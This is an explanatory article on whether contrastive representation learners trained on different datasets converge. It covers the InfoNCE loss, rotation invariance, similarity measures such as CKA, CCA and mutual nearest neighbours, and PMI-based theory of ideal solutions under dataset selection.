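# Do contrastive learners trained on different datasets converge to similar representations?

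## Contrastive learning and how two representations are compared

Contrastive learning trains neural networks on unlabeled data. The network, or encoder, turns each input (a photograph, a sentence, a clip of speech) into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding, which is typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training moves the points for inputs that belong together closer to each other and farther from the rest. Afterward, the distance between two points roughly measures how alike the inputs are, which is why search engines and image classifiers use such encoders.

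The question of whether such encoders learn similar spaces from different data became prominent after *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Contrastive learners are well suited to testing this idea because their training objective is simple enough to analyze mathematically and has been applied to very different data. But two spaces can agree in several senses, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the current disagreement about convergence to studies that measured different kinds of agreement.

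### Pairs and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning trains a model on pairs of inputs. A positive pair is two inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph. A negative pair is two inputs with no special connection. Negative pairs need no extra data collection, because each input can be paired with the partners of all the other inputs in its batch (the group of examples that the training program processes at once).

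van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss function that has since become standard, InfoNCE. Take an input $x$, its true partner $y_+$, and a list of $N$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that contains the true partner and $N-1$ negatives. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(s(x,y_+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(x,y_j)/\tau\big)}\right].$$

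Here $s$ is a similarity score between two representations. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), it is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner, so InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for picking the true partner from $N$ candidates. A model that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of $\log N$, about 5.5 for a batch of 256. The loss falls as the true partner's score rises relative to the others.

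Researchers commonly scale every representation to length one before scoring, and *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) does the same in its analysis. The representations then lie on a sphere, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is their inner product. The best possible score for a pair depends only on how much more often than chance the two inputs occur together in the training data. Any theoretical argument that separate learners should agree starts from this fact.

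Contrastive learners differ mainly in where their pairs come from. SimCLR, an image method from 2020, crops and recolors one photograph twice and treats the two versions as a positive pair. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP each have one encoder for images and another for text, and their positive pairs are web images with their captions. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. SigLIP is instead trained to decide separately, for each combination of image and caption, whether the two match.

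Text alone can also supply the pairs. The skip-gram word vectors of word2vec (2013) come from pairing words that appear near each other, and van den Oord and colleagues count word2vec among the earlier contrastive methods. Among sentence encoders, SimCSE can pair a sentence with itself by encoding it twice with different random noise inside the network, while others pair questions with their answers or sentences with their translations.

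### Why raw coordinates cannot be compared

If two groups each train an encoder and feed the same photograph to both, the two lists of numbers the encoders produce will not match entry by entry, even if the encoders have learned exactly the same thing.

The reason is a symmetry in the loss. InfoNCE depends on the representations only through inner products within one model. Let $f$ and $g$ be the two encoders of a model like CLIP (in SimCLR they are the same network), and let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which $Q^\top Q = I$. Applying $Q$ to every output of both encoders gives

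$$\langle Qf(x),\, Qg(y)\rangle = f(x)^\top Q^\top Q\, g(y) = \langle f(x), g(y)\rangle .$$

The scores and the loss all stay the same. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that this makes inner products between two models meaningless, even when their training data are identical, until someone fits a map from one space to the other. Coordinate 17 of one model has no particular connection to coordinate 17 of the other. If one model has 512 coordinates and the other 768, the inner product is not defined.

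Training doesn't determine the orientation either, so the orientation a network ends up with depends on its random starting weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that when these weights are drawn in the usual way, which favors no direction, rotating a layer's activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged.

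Some contrastive losses constrain the representations less than this. The original score of van den Oord and colleagues was the exponential of $z^\top W c$, where $z$ and $c$ are the two representations and $W$ is a trained matrix. Replacing $z$ with $Az$ and $W$ with $A^{-\top}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the score unchanged. So a space and a stretched or sheared copy of it can have the same loss. The same is true of word vectors when words and their contexts get separate vectors of unrestricted length. Scaling all vectors to length one largely removes this freedom, because stretching the space would move points off the unit sphere.

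### What could count as the same

To compare two models, researchers can run both on the same $n$ inputs and stack the resulting representations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. The strictest useful definition of "the same" is equality up to rotation, meaning $Y = XQ$ for some orthogonal $Q$. This holds exactly when the two models have the same kernel, the $n \times n$ table $XX^\top$ of inner products between the representations of all pairs of inputs. All lengths, angles and distances then agree. Researchers usually also ignore a shift of all the points together and a uniform change of scale.

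A looser sense of similarity allows any invertible linear map, $Y = XA$. A linear classifier can then extract the same information from either representation, but the shapes of the two point clouds may differ greatly, because the map can stretch one direction a hundredfold and leave another unchanged.

One can instead compare only the order of distances, without requiring a formula that links the vectors. If inputs 1 and 2 are closer together than inputs 3 and 4 in one model, the same must hold in the other. A weaker condition requires only that the distances from each input have the same order in both models. A still weaker one requires only that each input have the same $k$ nearest neighbors in both models, in any order. Shi and colleagues prove that each of these conditions implies the next.

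These criteria can be ranked roughly from strictest to loosest: equality up to rotation, equality up to a linear map, the same order of distances, and the same neighbors. Only equality up to rotation guarantees all the others. Equality up to a linear map doesn't guarantee the last two, because a linear stretch can reorder distances and so change which points are neighbors. The same order of distances doesn't guarantee a linear map either. Three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 can move to 0, 1 and 10 without changing the order of any distances, but no linear map with a shift moves them that way.

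How strict the comparison should be depends on what the agreement is for. A company that wants to replace its encoder but keep its stored vectors needs the two representations to be related by something close to a rotation, and it needs to know which rotation. A service that only recommends similar items needs only shared neighbors. The best fit also improves mechanically as a comparison allows more kinds of map. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) accordingly treats similarity as relative to the family of maps the observer may use, so two representations can look distinct when only rotations are allowed but identical when general linear maps are.

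### The measures

Real encoders never match exactly, so researchers need scores for how closely they match. The survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, catalogs more than thirty, but studies of convergence mostly use a handful of them. In the formulas below, each column of $X$ and $Y$ has had its mean subtracted.

Orthogonal Procrustes fitting looks for the best rotation directly. It finds the orthogonal $Q$ that minimizes the total mismatch,

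$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution takes one line of linear algebra: compute the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ and set $Q = UV^\top$. The leftover mismatch ignores rotations and reflections but does register differences in scale, unless one normalizes for scale beforehand. Procrustes also produces the map itself, which an experimenter can then try on inputs that played no part in the fit. That check matters. In a space with many dimensions, a small set of vectors at nearly right angles to one another will rotate onto almost any other such set, whatever the vectors stand for.

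Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) tests for agreement up to a linear map. It searches for a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then for another such pair uncorrelated with the previous one, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i ,$$

with $p$ the smaller of the two widths. Any invertible linear map of either representation leaves the score alone. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a cleaning step. Their method keeps only the directions that account for most of the variance in each representation, usually 99 percent, and applies CCA to what remains. They described the result as unaffected by affine maps (linear maps plus a shift), though Kornblith and colleagues observe that this holds only if the map does not change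 which directions survive the cut.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore invertible linear maps. Those in favor argue that the next layer of a network can undo any such map, leaving the network's behavior unchanged. Against this, Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, any measure that ignores these maps gives the same value for every full-rank representation. Two unrelated 1,024-dimensional encoders tested on 1,000 images would therefore get a perfect CCA score, barring degenerate cases. Kornblith and colleagues add that networks from different random starts tend to share their highest-variance directions, and that a measure that ignores stretching discards this evidence. This second point seems especially strong for contrastive encoders with unit-length outputs, because their loss distinguishes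 a stretch from a rotation.

The remaining geometric measures compare the relations among inputs inside each model, without fitting a map between the models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for comparing brain recordings with one another and with models. RSA calculates the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each model, lists the $n(n-1)/2$ values, and correlates the two lists. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so RSA belongs on the distance-order rung.

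Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a replacement for CCA, compares the two kernels entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two centered kernels, each treated as a single long vector. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, shifts and uniform scaling, but not uneven stretching. Every pair of inputs contributes, including unrelated pairs. Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend toward agreement when they used CKA. They thought its definition was too strict for their purpose, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

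They chose mutual $k$-nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) instead. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in one model and $N_Y(i)$ the corresponding set in the other, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

The mKNN score ignores how far away the neighbors are, their order within the set, and all inputs outside that set. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mKNN compares which inputs are related, while CKA, CCA and RSA use numerical values attached to the relations. Comparing mKNN with CKA therefore mixes two differences, whether the measure is local or global and whether it uses the neighbors' identities or distances.

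Model stitching asks something more practical: can one network use another's representation? Lenc and Vedaldi devised the technique in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool. One takes the lower layers of a network, $r$, and the upper layers of another network, $B_{>\ell}$, freezes both, and trains a single simple layer $s$ between them. The stitching penalty is the loss of performance compared with the intact network $B$:

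$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)\ -\ \mathcal{L}(B).$$

The stitching layer $s$ has to be simple, usually linear, or it could learn the task on its own. To check that it had not, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network, which performed badly. The penalty is measured in meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy, and does not depend on features that the task does not need. For example, adding a thousand columns of random noise to a representation would lower its CKA with the original, but the stitching layer can discard them.

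The two kinds of measure can disagree sharply about the same networks. When Bansal and colleagues compared networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, while the stitching penalty never exceeded about 5 percentage points. They read this as a weakness of CKA, but it could as easily mean that stitching is lenient. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that solved one task from different visual cues and still stitched together well, and calls such high scores misleading. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends, as a compromise, fitting the stitching layer to reproduce the other network's representation instead of fitting it to the task. A rich representation may also stand in for a poor one when the reverse fails, so Almudévar and Ortega call two representations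 functionally similar only if stitching works well in both directions.

### A worked example with four points

Four points are enough to show that the measures can disagree. Suppose one model places four inputs at east $(1,0)$, north $(0,1)$, west $(-1,0)$ and south $(0,-1)$, the corners of a square.

Suppose a second model has the same square rotated by 90 degrees. The cosine between matched points is then 0, as expected for unrelated vectors, even though the square's shape and size are unchanged. Procrustes alignment reverses the rotation and leaves no mismatch, and CKA and mKNN both equal 1.

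Now suppose the second model instead stretches the north–south axis threefold, so that north sits at $(0,3)$ and south at $(0,-3)$. Matched points still lie in the same directions, so their cosine is 1. CCA is also 1, because the stretch is linear. The matrices in the CKA formula are diagonal, with diagonal entries 2 and 2 for $X^\top X$, 2 and 18 for $Y^\top Y$, and 2 and 6 for $Y^\top X$, so CKA is $(4+36)/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{328}) \approx 0.78$.

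For mKNN with $k=2$, each corner of the original square has the two adjacent corners as its neighbors. After the stretch, north and south keep the same neighbors. East and west are now 2 apart and about 3.16 from the other two points, so each becomes the other's nearest neighbor and replaces one of its original neighbors. The overlap is 1 for north and south and ½ for east and west, for an average of 0.75.

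| Measure | Turned by 90° | Stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between matched points | 0 | 1 |
| Procrustes mismatch (0 is perfect) | 0 | 2.83 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| mKNN, $k=2$ | 1 | 0.75 |

RSA is zero because the two diagonals' contributions to the correlation cancel. In the square, the diagonals tie for the longest of the six distances, but after the stretch one is the longest and the other the shortest. With only four points, a small change can shift the score a lot. The mKNN score of 0.75 needs similar caution. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$, which is two thirds here.

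How the data are prepared can also change the result. Scaling every vector to length one, a common step before measuring, would turn this particular stretched figure back into the original square. If the stretch were tenfold instead of threefold, the north–south axis would carry just over 99 percent of the second model's variance. SVCCA usually keeps only enough axes to explain 99 percent of the variance, so it would drop the east–west axis from the comparison.

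### What differs between two runs

Two encoders can differ even when they are trained on the same data. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so changing the seed alone produces a different network. Encoders can also differ in architecture or in training objective. CLIP and SigLIP, for example, use different objectives. Differences in training data can be mild, as when two encoders get separate random samples from one source, or drastic, as when one learns from photographs and the other from computer-generated patterns.

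A comparison isolates the effect of the data only if it changes the data and holds everything else fixed. Its result should be judged against the agreement between two runs on the same data with different seeds, since even those do not agree perfectly. Publicly released models rarely allow such a comparison because they tend to differ in everything else as well. Close agreement between two such models shows that different data did not prevent them from learning similar representations, but poor agreement could have any of several causes.

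Researchers must also choose which inputs to use for the comparison. All the measures above require both models to process the same items, or matched ones, such as an image for a vision model and its caption for a language model. These items need not come from either training set. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by measuring mKNN for every pair on the same 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. Sixty of the models were contrastive encoders, trained on collections that ranged from standard photograph sets to synthetic images. A few of these encoders were trained on Places-365 itself, while others were trained without any photographs.

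A score therefore describes two models on the inputs used to compute it, and a narrow set of inputs can hide a large difference. In the four-point example, if all the test inputs fell on the east–west line, the original and stretched models would look identical by every measure in the table.

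## When the ideal solution is the same for two datasets

A contrastive learner with unlimited data and a fully flexible encoder would reach the lowest possible loss. Its scores would then depend only on the distribution of its training pairs, not on its architecture or random seed. If two datasets lead to the same ideal scores, learners trained on each should give similar scores when both come close to the ideal. Arguments from 2024 and 2026 identify pairs of datasets for which this holds, under conditions that real data meet only roughly.

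### Why the ideal score is pointwise mutual information

Suppose the training pairs are images and captions. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that a pair consists of image $x$ and caption $y$, and let $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ be the probabilities of each on its own. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log r(x,y),\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

PMI is zero when the image and caption occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often.

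When InfoNCE presents an image $x$ with $N$ captions in random order, the true partner comes from $p(y\mid x)$ and the others come from $p(y)$. Gupta and colleagues begin with the best guess anyone could make. If the true partner is in position $j$, the probability of this particular list is $p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{i\neq j}p(y_i)$. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule divides this quantity by its sum over all positions. Dividing top and bottom by $\prod_i p(y_i)$ then leaves

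$$P(j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_N)=\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_{k}r(x,y_k)} .$$

The cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum only when the model's own probabilities equal these. Those are proportional to $\exp S(x,y_j)$, where $S(x,y)=s(x,y)/\tau$ is the similarity divided by the temperature. For the two sets of probabilities to match on every list, any two captions $y$ and $y'$ must satisfy

$$\exp\big(S(x,y)-S(x,y')\big)=\frac{r(x,y)}{r(x,y')} .$$

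Taking logarithms shows that $S(x,y)-\log r(x,y)$ is the same for every caption. The ideal score is therefore

$$S(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+c(x).$$

The offset $c(x)$ may differ between images, because adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the probabilities. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) credits this result to van den Oord and colleagues and to two later groups.

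CLIP trains in both directions, which removes most of that freedom. Picking the right image for a caption gives the same formula with an offset $d(y)$ that depends only on the caption. Both formulas can hold only if $c(x)=d(y)$ for every image $x$ and caption $y$, so both offsets must equal a single constant $C$. Symmetry has the same effect in a model with one encoder, such as SimCLR, because swapping the two inputs changes neither the score nor the PMI. Huh and colleagues derive the same optimum for pair-by-pair losses like SigLIP's, where the constant is the logarithm of the odds that a training pair is positive.

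For example, a dataset might contain two images and two captions, where each image appears with its own caption with probability 0.4 and with the other caption with probability 0.1. Each image and each caption has a probability of 0.5 on its own, so $r$ is $0.4/0.25=1.6$ for a matching pair and $0.1/0.25=0.4$ for a mismatched one. The PMI values are 0.47 and −0.92, respectively. Given the first image and one copy of each caption, the ideal model assigns the right caption a probability of $1.6/(1.6+0.4)=0.8$.

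Two ideal models trained on the same distribution have the same scores up to an additive constant, and also up to a scale factor if their temperatures differ.

### One world recorded in two ways

Huh and colleagues use this result to argue that learners can agree even when they never receive the same kind of input. They imagine a world made of a sequence of discrete events $z_1,\dots,z_T$. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both mappings are one-to-one, meaning that each event always produces the same image and the same sentence, and no two different events share an image or a sentence.

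In this world, a positive pair is two observations that occur close together in time, and a negative pair is two observations from unrelated times. One learner sees only images, the other only sentences. Because each image stands for exactly one event, two images co-occur exactly as often as their events do, and so do the two matching sentences. The PMI tables are therefore identical. If $f_X$ is the ideal image encoder and $f_Y$ the ideal sentence encoder, with the temperature absorbed into the scale,

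$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle-c_X=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_Y(y_a),f_Y(y_b)\rangle-c_Y .$$

The two kernels differ only by a constant. The squared distance between points $a$ and $b$ is $K_{aa}+K_{bb}-2K_{ab}$, where $K$ is the kernel, so the constant cancels and both kernels give the same distances. Shi and colleagues point out that having identical distances is a far stronger form of similarity than having shared neighbors, which is what Huh and colleagues measured in real networks.

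An encoder can produce this kernel only if adding some constant to the PMI table gives a possible table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this holds when the world is smooth enough. Their sufficient condition is that each event's co-occurrence with itself, as measured by $r$, is at least $e^{N\delta}$ times the smallest $r$ between two different events, where $N$ is now the number of events and $\delta$ is the spread of PMI values between different events. With 1,000 events and a spread of 0.1, that factor is $e^{100}$. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and expect that weaker ones would be enough.

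They also looked for the effect in real data, using color. For vision, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart, sorted the pixels into a grid of colors, and computed the PMI of each pair of colors. For language, they put each of 20 color words in three short sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word, and averaged SimCSE's representations of the three sentences. They then arranged the colors from each source in three dimensions to match the measured dissimilarities as closely as possible. Both arrangements roughly resembled CIELAB, a color space whose distances are designed to match perceived differences. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gave a similar arrangement.

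The study illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence that separate learners converge. For images, the researchers calculated a PMI table directly instead of training an encoder. They rotated, rescaled and if necessary flipped each arrangement to fit CIELAB, and they showed the match in a figure without reporting a score. Color may also be an unusually easy case, because nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, which makes similar colors likely to co-occur in photographs.

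### Two selections from one source

The argument so far requires both learners to observe the same events equally often. Two web collections don't meet that requirement, since their makers crawl different sites and apply different filters. Gupta and colleagues therefore model each dataset as a selection from one underlying distribution $p^\star(x,y)$ of images and captions. Dataset $a$ gives each image a positive weight $u_a(x)$ and each caption a positive weight $v_a(y)$:

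$$p_a(x,y)=\frac{u_a(x)\,v_a(y)}{Z_a}\,p^\star(x,y),$$

where $Z_a$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A dataset maker who prefers sharp photographs gives them a high $u$, and one who wants English text gives English captions a high $v$.

To find the new PMI, one divides the new joint probability by the new probabilities of the image and the caption. The weights $u_a(x)$ and $v_a(y)$ cancel, but something is left over. An image becomes more common if its own weight is high, and also if the captions that tend to accompany it have high weights. The same holds for captions. The result is

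$$\mathrm{PMI}_a(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}^\star(x,y)-\log \bar v_a(x)-\log \bar u_a(y)+\log Z_a .$$

Here $\bar v_a(x)$ is the average weight of the captions that accompany image $x$ in the underlying distribution, and $\bar u_a(y)$ is the average weight of the images that accompany caption $y$. Gupta and colleagues assume that $\bar v_a(x)$ is the same for every image and $\bar u_a(y)$ is the same for every caption, meaning that selection in each modality is, on average, independent of the other. Both leftover terms are then constants. From this they prove that ideal learners trained on two such datasets give the same scores up to a constant, with either the InfoNCE or the SigLIP type of loss.

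The earlier example shows what this assumption does. Suppose a dataset maker triples the weight of the first caption and changes nothing else. After rescaling, the probabilities and PMI values are:

| Pair | Probability before | PMI before | Probability after | PMI after | Change in PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, caption 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.26 |
| Image 1, caption 2 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.05 | −1.18 | −0.26 |
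| Image 2, caption 1 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.15 | −0.56 | +0.36 |
| Image 2, caption 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.83 | +0.36 |

The assumption fails here because the captions that accompany the first image now have an average weight of $0.8\times3+0.2\times1=2.6$, against 1.4 for the second. The first image's scores therefore fall while the second image's rise, so the ideal scores no longer agree up to a single constant.

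One quantity survives the change. Add the PMI values of the two matching pairs and subtract those of the two mismatched pairs. This interaction term equals

$$\log\frac{p(x_1,y_1)\,p(x_2,y_2)}{p(x_1,y_2)\,p(x_2,y_1)},$$

which is $\log 16\approx 2.77$ both before and after. Each image and each caption appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so every weight of the form $u(x)v(y)$ cancels. The same is true of any two images and any two captions in a larger table. Without the independence assumption, the ideal scores for the two datasets therefore still agree up to a term for each row and a term for each column:

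$$S_1(x,y)=S_2(x,y)+a(x)+b(y).$$

This weaker agreement is still useful in practice. Reweighting captions alone adds only an image term $a(x)$, which doesn't change how captions rank for a given image but can change which image scores highest for a given caption. Subtracting the mean of each row and column from a score table removes both image terms and caption terms. If the scores are exact inner products, this is the same as subtracting the average image vector and the average caption vector before taking inner products. Gupta and colleagues subtract these averages when they compare real models, so their procedure may work for more selective datasets than their theorem covers.

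### How strict the condition is

For a finite set of images and captions, put the probabilities $p^\star(y\mid x)$ in a matrix $P$, with one row per image and one column per caption. The condition on the caption weights $v$ is then $Pv=k\mathbf{1}$, meaning that the average caption weight has the same value $k$ for every image. Constant weights always satisfy this, because each row of $P$ sums to one. If the columns of $P$ are linearly independent, the equation has only one solution for each $k$, so only constant weights satisfy it. In the example, the condition is $0.8v_1+0.2v_2=0.2v_1+0.8v_2$, which forces $v_1=v_2$.

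A filter can satisfy this condition only if it selects on a feature of the caption that is unrelated to the image. If every caption existed in English and French, and the language were chosen by coin toss, each English column of $P$ would be identical to its French counterpart. The columns would then not be independent, and a dataset maker could favor English without changing any image's average. On the actual web, French captions probably accompany more photographs of France, so a language filter would probably violate the condition. A text safety filter violates it even more clearly, since the captions it rejects tend to accompany particular kinds of image.

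However, small violations have little effect. If a caption filter accepts between 60 and 70 percent of the captions for every image, the image terms differ by at most $\log(0.7/0.6)\approx0.15$. If it accepts 90 percent for some images and 1 percent for others, they can differ by $\log 90\approx4.5$, almost ten times the PMI of a matching pair in the example. The theorem is therefore most useful for estimating how much disagreement a given filter could cause.

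Some selection rules don't fit the $u(x)v(y)$ form because they weight each pair as a whole. For example, LAION-400M and LAION-5B, two large open collections of web images and captions, contain only pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as similar. *LAION-5B* (2022) warns that such filtering might amplify the biases already present in CLIP. In the two-by-two example, a filter that keeps every matching pair but only half of the mismatched ones raises the interaction term from $\log 16$ to $\log 64$, a change that row and column terms can't undo.

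Two datasets built with the same pairwise filter could still share ideal scores, since the filter could count as part of the underlying distribution. The problem arises when only one dataset is filtered this way, or when the two filters differ. Selection methods other than automatic filters can also cause it. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) examined how images were chosen for ImageNet, the standard labeled photograph collection, and found a strong link between the image itself and its selection. Searching by text alone would have produced a different set of images.

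### Why real encoders only approximate the ideal

Even if two datasets have the same PMI table, no practical encoder can reproduce it exactly. The cosine between two representations lies between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 0.1 the scores span only 20 units, while the PMI of two inputs that never occur together is minus infinity. Gupta and colleagues also note that a score table built from $d$-dimensional representations has rank at most $d+1$. With 512 dimensions, the rank is at most 513, while the PMI table for 10,000 images and 10,000 captions could have a rank of up to 10,000.

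Researchers disagree about whether this shortfall matters. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) proves that if the scores equal PMI up to a constant, a linear classifier on the representations comes close to the best possible classifier. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) in effect argues that PMI can't be what makes representations useful, because the bounded cosine works better in practice than an unbounded inner product, which could match PMI more closely. They can both be right, since matching PMI may be enough for good performance but not necessary for it.

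The shortfall matters for convergence because two learners can approximate the same table in different ways. The training loss weights errors on common pairs more heavily, so two datasets with the same PMI but different mixtures of images can have different best approximations in 512 dimensions. Word vectors depend on frequency in the same way. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) cites Levy and Goldberg's result that word vectors amount to a low-rank, weighted factorization of a PMI table.

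*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) avoids the dimension problem by analyzing a different family of learners. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) moves the representations of a positive pair together, while a separate loss term keeps all the representations from collapsing to one point. In one version, this term makes the $k$ coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The best $k$-dimensional representation then consists of the leading $k$ non-constant eigenvectors of a normalized table of positive pairs, with entries $p(z,z')/\sqrt{p(z)p(z')}$. It is unique up to rotation if the last eigenvalue kept is larger than the first one dropped. Two learners therefore agree up to rotation, even with few dimensions, if their positive pairs connect the same states of the world equally often.

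They also bound what happens when the pairs differ. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two normalized tables and $\delta$ is the eigenvalue gap in the second, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations, after the best rotation, is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\lVert A_1-A_2\rVert_F .$$

A small difference in the pairs can thus cause a large disagreement only if the gap is small. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18 percent of the full bound. But the bound assumes that each state is equally common in both datasets, and selection tends to change how common states are. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions of their exact theorem.

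The loss function has to match as well. The spectral contrastive loss, a close relative of InfoNCE, has an ideal kernel that follows $r$ itself instead of its logarithm. Shi and colleagues analyze a small artificial world in which both losses have exact solutions. If $D$ is the squared distance between two points for the ideal InfoNCE learner at temperature $t$, the spectral learner's is

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

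after scaling to unit length. The formula preserves the order of all distances but compresses the long ones, so the two learners share every neighbor set while their CKA stays below 1. Changing the temperature of InfoNCE, by contrast, merely rescales all squared distances in this world, provided the rescaled kernel remains possible.

This prediction did not hold for trained networks. Shi and colleagues trained image encoders with the two losses on 500,000 small images, and all 64 pairs of encoders disagreed even on which images were neighbors. After a shift and rescaling, fitting the best increasing function of distance removed a median of only 15 percent of the remaining mismatch. Even in the artificial world, exact agreement on the order of all distances required about 17 billion examples. An ideal solution can therefore be a poor guide to what a network learns from a realistic amount of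 data.

### When the datasets carry different information

The one-to-one assumption in Huh and colleagues' argument is false for most sensors. They note that touch conveys an object's shape but not its color. A red ball and a green ball of the same size and material feel identical, so a touch encoder must give them the same representation, while an image encoder can represent them differently. Captions also omit most of what a photograph shows, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious image.

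Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases the information the two inputs share would limit how far agreement can rise. They offer this as a starting point, without proof. Balestriero and LeCun still describe lossy observations as an open problem for the contrastive argument.

Datasets can also differ in which things appear together. Snow often appears with houses and streets in photographs from Norway, but almost only on a mountain top in photographs from Kenya. The interaction terms therefore differ, so reweighting images and captions separately cannot turn one dataset into the other. If a dataset contains no medical scans, its loss doesn't directly constrain how the encoder represents them. Their representations then depend on the encoder's architecture and what it learned from other images.

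The ideal score depends on probabilities and not on particular files, so the theory predicts the same solution for two large samples from the same distribution, even if they have no files in common. But most photographs appear only once in a training set, so the data give no direct estimate of how often two particular images are paired. Encoders have to generalize from similar images, and the theorems about ideal scores do not guarantee that two encoders will generalize in the same way.

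A last difficulty is specific to methods such as SimCLR, where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the cropping program produces two particular crops together. Two laboratories that start from the same photographs will get different PMI tables if only one of them recolors its crops. Two crops of a photograph also share its lighting and viewpoint, which a caption rarely mentions. Balestriero and LeCun prove, for their idealized learners, that an encoder uses some of its dimensions for such details whenever the crops preserve them more reliably than the least stable scene feature the encoder would otherwise represent. A rotation cannot match those dimensions to anything in a text encoder.

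They also tested the effect of the pairing rule on video clips. One image encoder learned from crops of a single frame, the other from different frames of the same clip. They compared both with DINOv2, a widely used image encoder whose positive pairs are crops. The mKNN overlap with DINOv2 was 0.144 for the encoder trained on crops and 0.132 for the one trained on frames. The difference is small, but the encoder trained on crops had the higher overlap for every random seed.

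Two photograph collections can have different ideal solutions even when the same program crops them. Two photographs are linked only if a crop of one could look like a crop of the other, so the links depend on how densely the collection covers similar scenes. A chain of similar crops can connect two beach photographs in a collection with thousands of them, but may not exist in a collection with only a few.

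## Recovering the hidden factors behind the data

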